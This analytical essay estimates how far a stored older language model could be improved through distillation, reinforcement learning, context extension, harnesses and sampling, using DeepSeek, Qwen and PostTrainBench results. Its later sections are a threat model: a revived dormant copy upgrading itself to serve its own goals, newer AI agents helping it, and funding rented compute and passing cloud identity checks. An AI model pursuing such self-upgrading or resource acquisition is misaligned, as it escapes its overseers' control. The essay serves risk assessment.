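| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
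|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, as Alibaba released it | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After reinforcement learning (DeepSeek) | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| After training on 1,000 examples (s1) | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| The same, with "Wait" added | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| After training on 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The first row is the exact starting score for s1 but only approximates the starting score for DeepSeek's versions, which were trained from the raw base model. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first s1 gain is from 8 correct answers to 15. Even so, that is a large improvement for 7 chip-hours of training. Distillation from R1 clearly beat more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a model of the same size.

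After distillation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.4 percent on AIME 2024 and the 70-billion version scored 70.0 percent, while GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, scored 9.3 percent. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also beat GPT-4o on AIME, with 28.9 percent, but scored only 33.8 percent on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9. Imitating long reasoning seems to help a small model more with competition mathematics than with questions that also need broad knowledge.

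In the s1 experiment, choosing training examples at random, or only for length or variety, lowered AIME scores by about 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 examples added little. Only about 54 percent of the examples chosen for s1 had correct answers, which suggests that the model was learning a way of working rather than the solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the weights.

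A better teacher can improve the same student again. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a follow-up, s1.1, in which the researchers replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's. Muennighoff and colleagues report that this version was better. An old model could be upgraded this way each time a stronger teacher appeared. However, the students in all these experiments were only months older than their teachers. A teacher five years newer might skip steps that an old student can't fill in, or rely on facts the student has never seen.

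### Lengthening the context window

An old model's context window may be too small for a modern harness, but further training can lengthen it.

A model needs information about the order of the tokens in its context window. Many models encode a token's position by rotating some of the numbers that represent it, by an angle that grows with its distance from the start. If all the training texts had fewer than 8,000 tokens, training never included the angles for position 30,000, and the model's output usually breaks down there.

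A common solution is to compress the positions. Dividing every position by four gives token 32,000 the angle that token 8,000 used to have, so all the angles stay within the range the model was trained on. Neighbouring tokens are now closer together than they were in training, so engineers train the model briefly on long documents until it adapts. In 2023, researchers at Meta used this method to extend the company's LLaMA models from about 2,000 tokens to about 32,000, with roughly 1,000 steps of further training.

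A model with a larger window may not use it well. It may accept 64,000 tokens and still miss an error message in the middle, so it would probably also need training on long records of agents at work. Running it can also take a lot of computation, because the standard design compares every new token with all the earlier ones. Newer models often have designs that reduce this computation. LG's EXAONE-4.0, for example, has three layers that attend only to nearby text for every layer that attends to all of it. Changing an old model's structure like that would take more training than squeezing its positions to extend the window, and might damage its existing abilities.

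### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones reliably. The answer affects how much an old model could improve without a newer model to learn from.

The *Elicitation* essay takes the second view and compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car. Teams improve the rest of the car throughout the season, and the best ones gain more that way than from a new chassis. The essay cites an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers improved its later training and left most of the pre-training unchanged.

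*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this view by giving models many attempts at each problem. If reinforcement learning adds ability, a trained model should solve problems that its original version can't solve in hundreds of attempts. The study compared Qwen and Llama models before and after training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

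The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version. In a separate experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share solved in 256 attempts.

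Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. It had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

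Distillation, by contrast, apparently increased the number of problems a model could solve. A Qwen model trained on R1's outputs did better than its original version at every number of attempts tested.

GRPO's third step helps explain the difference. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning are the ones on which every attempt fails, so they provide no signal to learn from. A teacher's solution can supply the missing method. The paper argues that reinforcement learning can also get past this limit if the training problems are arranged in a suitable curriculum.

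### The case for longer training

Yue and colleagues' models may not have trained for long enough. One of their programming models had only 832 steps of reinforcement learning. ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") ran for thousands of steps and, according to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), showed that reasoning could keep improving over that time. *RLVE* (2025) reports that ProRL used more than 20,000 hours on H100 chips and about 136,000 problems to train a model of just 1.5 billion parameters.

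*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared the ProRL model with the model it was trained from on puzzles including graph colouring, in which the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. On a hard version, the original model solved 12 percent in one attempt and 98 percent when allowed 1,024 attempts. The ProRL model solved 96 percent in one attempt, so training had made it far more reliable at something the original could already do.

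With networks of 20 points, the original model solved none of the puzzles in one or two attempts, while the ProRL model solved 88 percent in one and 98 percent in two. This looks more like a new ability. Two attempts per puzzle could be too few to reveal a small chance of success, but the original model's drop to zero is striking because it had solved 10 percent of the 15-point puzzles on its first attempt. *The Invisible Leash* also reports tasks on which the ProRL model no longer found solutions that the original could find.

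*BroRL* (2025) reports that prolonged training also stopped helping, with the ProRL model reaching a plateau after 3,000 steps and eventually getting worse when training continued in the same way. The model began improving again when it made more attempts at each problem. This fits how GRPO works. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15 percent chance of including a success to learn from. With 512 attempts, the chance is over 99 percent.

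New kinds of problems also helped. *RLVE* trained the saturated model on a large collection of puzzles whose difficulty adapted to the model's progress. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 chip-hours, while continuing on the old problems for 3,600 chip-hours added only 0.49. A plateau can therefore reflect the available training material rather than a limit in the weights. Someone working on an old model in 2031 could have much better material, perhaps written by newer models.

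### Similar scores without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more likely, a better method of choosing among the model's own answers should have a similar effect. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) on three small models, using a method that doesn't change the weights or check whether answers are correct.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Karan and Du raised these probabilities to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another became sixteen times as likely. They couldn't do this for every possible answer, so they approximated it. Their program has the model write part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions, and repeats the process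 as the answer grows.

This differs from the usual method of favouring the most likely next token. Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers begin with "A" and all continue the same way, while 50 percent begin with "B" and split equally between two continuations. The usual method favours B because it is the more likely first token. Karan and Du's method favours A because it leads to the most likely complete answer, at 40 percent compared with 25 percent for each answer beginning with B. It can therefore avoid likely openings that don't lead to any one likely answer.

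On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6 percent with ordinary sampling, 74.8 percent with the new method and 78.5 percent after reinforcement learning. On a programming benchmark, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, the new method scored slightly higher than the trained model, at 57.3 percent compared with 53.7 percent. The new method used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

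Karan and Du's result suggests that a strictly frozen model can get much of the benefit of light reinforcement learning. But low-temperature sampling alone had already raised the MATH-500 score to 69.0 percent, about two-thirds of the gain from training. The training was also quite limited. The trained model's answers averaged only 671 tokens, while R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of competition problems. A majority vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, far below R1's 79.8. Karan and Du's method may be better than voting, but their experiments don't show that it could close a gap of that size.

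### New skills from old ones

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes the two sides look less opposed. It examined 29 school-level arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper also found that the largest early changes inside the model concerned the format of its answers, and that sustained training then modestly improved its reasoning. These problems are easy, so the result provides little evidence about tasks that the original model never solves.

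*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which base models could already check their work and backtrack, and reasoning training mainly taught them when to do so. In one study, starting Qwen3's response with a word such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The cue came from Qwen3's training data, so a model from 2023 might have no equivalent.

However, making a model more reliable at each step can greatly improve its performance on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, so no practical number of attempts would reveal the ability. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 percent, its chance of finishing rises to 36 percent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities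 this way, by perfecting small steps that the model can already take and joining them into solutions it couldn't previously produce.

*Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence that models can learn to join steps. It trained models on pairs of problems in which the answer to the first became part of the second, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69 percent, compared with 40 percent after reinforcement learning on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78 and 58 percent. These gains are substantial, but average scores can't show whether the problems were impossible for the models before.

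*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found something similar in a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. After reinforcement learning, models could handle puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and expressions with structures they had not practised. Some structures remained difficult even when they had no more levels than others the models had mastered.

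A model may need to see a few examples of skills being combined before reinforcement learning can improve its ability to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems with three to five parts if they had already seen worked examples of two-part problems. Models that knew the individual skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve. According to the paper, this conflicts with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

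*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled every stage of training, so its researchers knew what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning let models solve more problems within 128 attempts only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach. These conditions could explain why other studies disagree. Training on problems that are too easy only makes success more reliable, and problems that are too hard give the model no signal to learn from.

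### How much further an old model could go

If reinforcement learning only makes existing ability reliable, an old model's ceiling was set when its pre-training ended. An assessor could estimate that ceiling before the model goes into storage by giving the model hundreds of attempts at each task. Better training methods would bring the upgraded model closer to the ceiling but not above it.

A better training method could still greatly improve a model's first attempts, even if it never enabled the model to solve problems that were previously beyond it. Yue and colleagues compared the share of problems a trained model solved in one attempt with the share its original version solved in 256 attempts. For all six training methods they tried, the original version's share was more than 40 percentage points higher.

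If reinforcement learning can build new skills step by step, how far an old model can improve depends on how much computation the operator can use and how good the training problems are. A test before storage would then underestimate how far the model can improve. Each round of training could bring harder problems within reach, and the next round could train on them. But *BroRL* and *RLVE* show that this process can stall until someone changes the method or the problems, so it is unlikely to continue indefinitely on its own.

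The evidence seems to favour a position between these two. Most of the measured gains come from making existing abilities reliable, and a model that performs each step more reliably can complete longer tasks. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning alone can supply an idea or method that the model never produces. Distillation can supply one, so access to a newer teacher model may matter more than the choice of reinforcement learning method.

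Most of this research uses small models and problems with short, checkable answers, so it doesn't settle whether a very large model could learn to act well over several weeks. Yue and colleagues suggest that training with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities. They also found that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, so a version of the old model from before its reinforcement learning, if one survived, might be a better starting point than the finished model.

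### Knowledge the model never had

Reasoning can't supply most facts that are missing from the weights. A model stored in 2026 could solve a new mathematics problem, but it couldn't deduce the name of a software company founded in 2029.

DeepSeek's R1 improved on V3 much more in math than in factual recall. V3 scored 39.2 percent on AIME 2024, a math competition, and R1 scored 79.8. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, V3 scored 24.9 percent and R1 scored 30.1. Longer reasoning doesn't fix weak factual recall either, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which tested 14 reasoning models with different amounts of reasoning.

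Supervised fine-tuning can add some facts. It works best for a narrow subject on which the operator has plenty of text, ideally with the same facts expressed in many ways. A model that has read a fact only once or twice may repeat the original sentence but fail to use the fact in a new situation. Bringing a model up to date on five years of science, software and world events would take so much text that the work would start to resemble pre-training.

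Experiments suggest that gaps deliberately left in a model's knowledge can be hard to fill later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models that never learned certain dangerous material because their developers filtered it out of the pre-training data. The paper presents this as a safeguard that resists tampering, even by people who can change the weights. A little fine-tuning may bring back knowledge that a model was later trained to withhold, but a model that never learned the material has to learn it from the beginning.

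An old model's ignorance of later events is similar, since its weights hold no knowledge of them for further training to bring out. But filtering leaves a gap in one chosen subject, whereas an old model lacks everything after its training data ends. Resistance to tampering also depends on how much data and computation the tamperer has, so it doesn't prove that further training can never fill a gap.

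Document retrieval, in which the harness searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, is usually the easier solution. It can also fill deliberate gaps in a model's knowledge, provided someone can find the missing information. Reasoning training may make retrieval more useful. On FRAMES, a test of answering questions from long documents, R1 scored 82.5 percent and V3 scored 73.3 percent, a larger gain than on factual recall.

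Retrieval works well for a single fact, such as the current price of a train ticket, and less well when the model lacks the background needed to choose what to search for. An old model given the manual for a programming language invented in 2029 could probably write simple programs and correct them from the error messages. It would have more trouble detecting that programmers had abandoned its whole approach because of a security flaw, unless the manual mentioned this or the model searched for it. A subject that takes hundreds of documents to understand may also exceed the model's context window, even after an extension.

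In the *Interplay* experiments, models needed only minimal exposure to a new kind of context during pre-training for reinforcement learning to reliably extend their skills to it. An old model may therefore adapt well to new versions of things covered in its training data, such as an updated operating system. It would be at the greatest disadvantage with something that had no counterpart in that data, though a newer model could help by choosing what text to give it.

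## What happens when every upgrade is applied to one model

Suppose a model fails 60 out of 100 tasks. A better harness alone would fix 30 of the failures, and further training alone would fix 24. If neither upgrade undoes the other's fixes, the two together could fix anywhere from 30 to all 60.

Together, the upgrades would fix only 30 failures if the harness fixed every failure that training fixes. For example, a harness that makes a model test its program before finishing catches many of the same mistakes as training the model to recheck its work. If the upgrades are unrelated, the harness fixes half of the 60 failures and training fixes 40 percent of the rest. That leaves 60 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18 failures, so 42 are fixed. If the upgrades fix entirely different failures, they fix 54. The total can be higher only if some tasks need both upgrades.

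The gains from different upgrades often overlap. When Hu and colleagues combined all their harness parts, the total gain was smaller than the sum of the gains from the two best parts. But one upgrade can also make another more valuable. In *DeepSeek-R1*, majority voting among 16 answers raised the AIME 2024 score of R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. That fixed about 40 percent of its remaining errors. For GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, a vote among 64 answers fixed less than 5 percent. The two models differ in other ways too, but reasoning training had probably made the correct answer the most common one on many more questions.

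### One base model over a year

DeepSeek's models are a good public test of combined upgrades because the company kept improving descendants of one base model. The table shows the main versions' percentage scores. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of academic subjects, and AIME 2025 is the following year's edition of the mathematics contest.

| Version | Training text added to the V3 base | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | SWE-bench Verified |
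|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | none | 59.1 | 75.9 | 39.2 | – | 42.0 |
| R1 (January 2025) | none | 71.5 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | none | 81.0 | 85.0 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 44.6 |
| V3.1 (August 2025) | 839 billion tokens | 80.1 | 84.8 | 93.1 | 88.4 | 66.0 |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | about 1.8 trillion tokens | 82.4 | 85.0 | – | 93.1 | 73.1 |

The first three versions are the cleanest comparison because they appear to share a base model. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base, and Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* states that R1-0528 still used it. That is a minor news source, but the claim is plausible because DeepSeek went back to the same base for V3.1 three months later. In about five months, then, new post-training raised the score on PhD-level science questions by 22 points and more than doubled the AIME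 2024 score.

Some of that gain came from using more inference compute. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*, the May update used an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME 2025 question, compared with 12,000 for the original R1. DeepSeek had limited V3's answers to about 8,000 tokens in its tests, so an average R1-0528 answer would have exceeded that limit.

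V3 had also already received some reasoning training, so the gain from R1's training is smaller when measured from V3 than from a model with none. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on answers derived from an internal R1 model. The same kind of distillation raised the MATH-500 score of an earlier model, V2.5, from 74.6 to 83.2 percent. On AIME 2024, the gain is 41 points from V3 to R1, but 62 points from the raw base model to R1-Zero.

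### What the upgrades cost

DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training at $5.576 million, assuming that an H800 chip costs $2 an hour to rent:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context window | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |

These figures exclude earlier research and trial runs. Even so, post-training was only about 0.2 percent of the total, so there was plenty of room to do more. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pre-training cost. At V3's prices, that would be more than $500,000, or over 50 times what DeepSeek spent on V3's post-training.

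V3.1 is harder to classify as an upgrade of the same model, even in the loose sense of "frozen", because its base received so much extra training. DeepSeek states on the model page that it trained the original V3 base on 630 billion more tokens at a context length of 32,000 and 209 billion at 128,000. That adds only about 6 percent to V3's original 14.8 trillion tokens, but training on long documents takes more compute per token. The first stage was 10 times as long as its counterpart for V3, and the second was 3.3 times as long. If each stage used as much compute per token as its V3 counterpart, the extra training took between 15 and 45 percent as much compute as the original pre-training.

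For V3.2, DeepSeek trained the model on another 946 billion tokens, mainly to adapt it to a way of handling long texts that takes less computation. It then compared an experimental version with the last version of V3.1, using the same post-training strategy for both, and found that they performed about equally well. V3.2's later gains therefore probably came mostly from post-training, though the added text may still have helped by making up for some harm from the new design.

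The table's rows through R1-0528 show what upgrades did for the unchanged base. The last two rows show what a well-equipped developer can do if it also resumes pre-training.

### Gains that interfered with each other

As DeepSeek added stages of training to R1, some scores rose while others fell. R1-Zero reasoned well but often mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek trained the next version on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, followed by more reinforcement learning. That version scored 71.7 percent on following instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6, but its score on the AIME 2024 math exam was 59.0 percent, down from 77.9.

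Later stages recovered the loss on AIME, and the finished R1 scored 79.8 percent. But it still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond (71.5 percent, down from 75.8) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 percent, down from 88.1). No single version achieved the best score on every test, so an assessor who combined the best scores from different stages would overstate what the model could do.

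DeepSeek had more success combining abilities in V3.2. It trained separate specialists from the same base in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and then trained a single model on their outputs. That model did only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning practically closed the gap. So one model can combine several narrow upgrades, although DeepSeek needed a lot of training to do it. An operator with less computing power could keep several specialised copies and have the harness choose among them.

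### Reasoning and tool use

Reasoning training did very little to improve DeepSeek's models as agents. In DeepSeek's own harness, the reasoning model R1-0528 repaired 44.6 percent of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 45.4 percent for V3-0324, a March 2025 version of V3 without long reasoning. On an early version of Terminal-Bench, R1-0528 scored 5.7 percent and V3-0324 scored 13.3 percent.

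*DeepSeek-R1* offers an explanation for the original R1's results on software work. Checking such work takes so long that DeepSeek had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it. V3.1 had much more training in using tools, and without long reasoning it scored 66.0 percent on software repair and 31.3 percent on Terminal-Bench. The V3 base could therefore still improve with suitable training, though the extra pre-training may account for part of the gain. An assessor who looked only at software repair in May 2025 might have concluded that the base had already reached its limit.

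For V3.2, DeepSeek generated 1,827 artificial environments in which a model must use tools to solve tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. One task is planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou, with limits on meals and tickets that depend on the price of the hotel. Training on these environments improved scores on tool-use benchmarks that the model had not been trained on, while training only on programming and web search did not. The total gain from upgrades measured on one kind of task may therefore leave out large gains still available on another.

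After V3.2 had this agent training, turning on long reasoning added 1 point on SWE-bench Verified but more than 9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the command-line test. The two upgrades apparently overlapped on routine repairs but complemented each other on more varied jobs. The Terminal-Bench gain also depended on the harness. DeepSeek had to use Claude Code because Terminus, which is often used for that benchmark, didn't work properly with the way V3.2 retains its reasoning.

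Web research shows even more clearly how upgrades can reinforce each other. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, R1-0528 scored 8.9 percent in a fixed workflow, and V3.1 scored 30.0 percent in a harness that let it search over many turns. V3.2 scored 51.4 percent, but more than 20 percent of its attempts ran out of context. Its score rose 16 points, to 67.6 percent, when the harness deleted all earlier tool results each time the context window was nearly full. This simple change helped because V3.2 could keep searching productively after the deletion. A model that soon stopped searching or repeated itself would have gained much less.

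Running separate searches and choosing one result gave V3.2 a similar score but used many more steps. Both methods let the model search for longer, so an assessor shouldn't expect combining them to give the sum of their gains.

### Testing what an adversary could do

DeepSeek was trying to build useful products. OpenAI ran an experiment closer to the assessor's question before its August 2025 release of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined adversary might, and then compared it with other open models and stronger closed ones.

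The fine-tuned model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model released about four months earlier. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its risk framework that calls for stronger safeguards, in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area.

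OpenAI's experiment is stronger evidence about what a capable adversary could do than METR's experiment on GPT-4, where METR had only restricted access to fine-tuning. OpenAI had the weights and some of the best training software in the world, and it tested dangerous abilities directly. But it was also testing its own product, and the results helped it decide to release the model. The experiment covered only two areas and used 2025 methods, so it can't establish what someone could do with the same weights in 2030.

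*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Princeton University researchers, examined how much an adversary could achieve with very little computation. With 8 hours on a single H100 chip, or the equivalent, and no outside help, the researchers raised a security agent's score on InterCode CTF, a set of practice hacking exercises, by more than 40 percent of its starting value. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip, that computing time would cost about $16.

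The gain is a percentage of the starting score, so a rise from 50 to 70 percent would be a 40 percent improvement. The same percentage gain can't apply to every model, since one that started at 80 percent would have to reach 112 percent. The exercises also have clear answers, which make it easy to see what worked. Wei and colleagues distinguish settings in which an agent can start afresh from those in which its earlier actions have lasting effects, as they usually do in real networks.

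The two studies are compatible, because a cheap upgrade can produce a large relative gain on practice exercises even if a much more thorough effort still leaves a model behind a stronger one. Wei and colleagues' result is mainly a reason not to trust tests that run an agent exactly as its developer supplied it.

### Recognising a plateau

As upgrades accumulate, scores may stop rising because the model already answers nearly every question on the test correctly. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 93.1 percent on AIME 2025, and Speciale, a version trained with a weaker penalty for long answers, scored 96.0 percent. Further upgrades could raise Speciale's score by at most four points, however much the model improved.

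MMLU-Pro is more informative because its scores still had room to rise. DeepSeek's reasoning models stayed between 84.0 and 85.0 percent from January to December 2025 despite repeated rounds of upgrades, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 90.1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's narrower general knowledge to its having had less total training computation than the leading closed models, and proposes more pre-training as the remedy. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training improves reasoning more than knowledge.

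More tokens also brought smaller returns. On GPQA Diamond, Speciale scored 85.7 percent with about 16,000 tokens per question, V3.2 scored 82.4 percent with less than half as many, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9 percent with about 8,000. On Humanity's Last Exam, Speciale scored 30.6 percent with 35,000 tokens per question, V3.2 scored 25.1 percent with 21,000, and Gemini scored 37.7 percent with 15,000.

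How soon a plateau appears depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared offensive and defensive security work at different levels of spending. Success at hacking exercises rose steadily as agents spent more. On defensive investigations, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls, and agents that used a lot of tools often did worse. A plateau on one kind of security task is therefore weak evidence of a plateau on another.

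A plateau is convincing only if the test allows higher scores, larger token budgets don't help, and several different kinds of training have failed to raise the score. V3's software repair scores met the first condition in May 2025 but would have failed the third by August.

### Putting bounds on the total

An assessor can use measurements like these to bracket a model's potential without predicting how every pair of upgrades will interact:

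1. Apply the available upgrades to the stored model together, leave out any that lower its score, and increase the token budget until the results level off.
2. Take the best result from a complete system as a lower bound, and record its date and cost.
3. Test newer models on the same tasks, with the same tools and comparable upgrades. Their best result is a provisional ceiling.
4. Repeat this for each dangerous ability, since a model may be much closer to the ceiling on one than on another.

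The first bound is fairly firm. If one operator has reached a certain score with the weights, another with the same resources should be able to match it, unless the score came from training on the test questions. But the bound reflects only what is possible at the time, and it can soon be far too low. In January 2025, R1-Zero had the best GPQA Diamond score of any model built on V3's base, at about 76 percent. The best score rose to 81.0 percent by May and, with extra pre-training, to 85.7 percent by December.

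The ceiling is inferred rather than measured. Newer models can use the same upgrades as old ones and usually have better pre-training, so an old model is unlikely to beat them across a wide range of hard tasks. It can still beat them on a few. Speciale narrowly outscored Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2025 and another mathematics contest, though it used at least 50% more tokens. A smaller or badly trained newer model would set a poor ceiling, so the assessor should use the best newer model available.

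For V3's descendants in December 2025, this method gives a range from 85.7 to 91.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, and from 30.6 to 37.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. With a search tool, V3.2 scored 40.8 on that exam and Gemini 45.8. Search narrowed the gap from about 13 points to 5, so an assessor who tested the two models without search would have overstated Gemini's advantage. For the base with no added pre-training, the lower bound would have to come from R1-0528, which scored 17.7 on the same exam without tools.

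Release dates offer another check on the total. DeepSeek found V3 broadly similar to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On reasoning tests, it judged V3.2 about level with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. V3's descendants therefore made roughly as much progress in 12 months as other companies' models had made in 10 to 15. On this measure, upgrades and extra pre-training came close to offsetting a year of obsolescence. However, these are DeepSeek's own tests, and V3 was further behind the reasoning models that already existed in December 2024.

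That year was probably unusually favourable to an old base. Reasoning training was new, and V3 had received very little post-training. V3's base also became outdated slowly because leading companies were concentrating on post-training instead of much larger pre-training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

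Epoch AI expected this to change, because post-training was becoming too expensive to keep growing so quickly. A tenfold increase is cheap when post-training costs 1 percent as much as pre-training. For V3.2, where the share was already more than 10 percent, another tenfold increase would cost more than the original pre-training. A copy stored in 2026 would already have benefited from much of that spending, and over five years it would probably compete with several generations of better pre-trained models. Projecting DeepSeek's gains from one good year over all five would therefore overestimate how well the copy keeps up with newer models.

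## What an upgrade requires: hardware, data, skill and a reason to use the old model

DeepSeek had a large computing cluster, an experienced research team and a commercial reason to keep improving V3. A dormant copy comes with none of these, so someone has to supply them. The requirements depend on who does the upgrading.

The revived model might upgrade itself. It would need computers to run on, more computers for any training, money for both, and enough skill to manage an engineering project lasting hours or days. The upgrade would also have to serve its current goals, and it might not, because training could change them.

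Other AI systems might carry out the upgrade. Newer agents would probably be better engineers than the old model, so the old model's skill would hardly matter, but the hardware would cost just as much. The agents would also need a reason to help. They might share the old model's aims, or they might carry out a request without knowing anything about the model they were improving.

People might also upgrade an old model. They can rent hardware legally, and many engineers know how to fine-tune a model, but most of them have no reason to spend the effort on an old one.

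### Upgrades that wait for a dormant copy

Many upgrades are free. Anyone can download OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and other open-source harnesses, and the best-known prompting methods are in published papers. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it trained them, and the code and 1,000 training examples for s1 are also public. Such work accumulates while a copy is dormant, so someone who restarts the copy after five years can use what others released in the meantime.

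Newer open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may be the most valuable free resource for upgrading an old model, because the old model can learn from their outputs. Some other free material won't work with an old model. For instance, new training software may not support its design, although older versions would probably still be available.

Hardware is the main expense. A better prompt or harness needs little more than the chips that run the model. A model the size of V3, with 671 billion parameters, takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A common method of fine-tuning every weight uses about 16 bytes per weight, for a total of nearly 11 terabytes, or about 135 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $6,500 a day. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters avoids most of the extra memory.

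A company or a well-funded criminal group could afford either option. A revived model acting alone would first have to get the money and open an account with a cloud provider, and in early 2026 models could not reliably pass the identity checks for opening one.

Someone also has to choose among the free tools and get them to work. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that, besides programming, an agent doing this work has to plan repeated experiments, build suitable training data, keep training jobs stable, test the results and keep track of it all over many hours.

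### How well AI agents train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this skill directly. It gave an AI agent internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip to improve a small base model's score on a benchmark. The agent received no starter code, training data or advice about methods. It could train the model however it liked, as long as it didn't use the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model.

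Each agent faced 28 combinations of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks covered competition mathematics, school arithmetic, science, short programs, tool calls, creative writing and medical conversations. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own post-training had improved scores less.

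In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing short programs. It found a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test questions. Its first training job, with about 203,000 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours, so Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a second job. The trained model would not load until Opus downloaded a missing configuration file. After one more round of training, Gemma solved 37 percent of the test problems, up from zero. The agent's tokens cost $4.62, and ten hours of chip time cost up to about $30.

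The average scores, with the developers' own releases for comparison, were:

| What produced the result | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Max or GLM-4.7 as the agent | 7.2–7.5% |
| No training | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) as the agent | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) as the agent | 17.1% |
| No training, but a few solved examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) as the agent | 23.2% |
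| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

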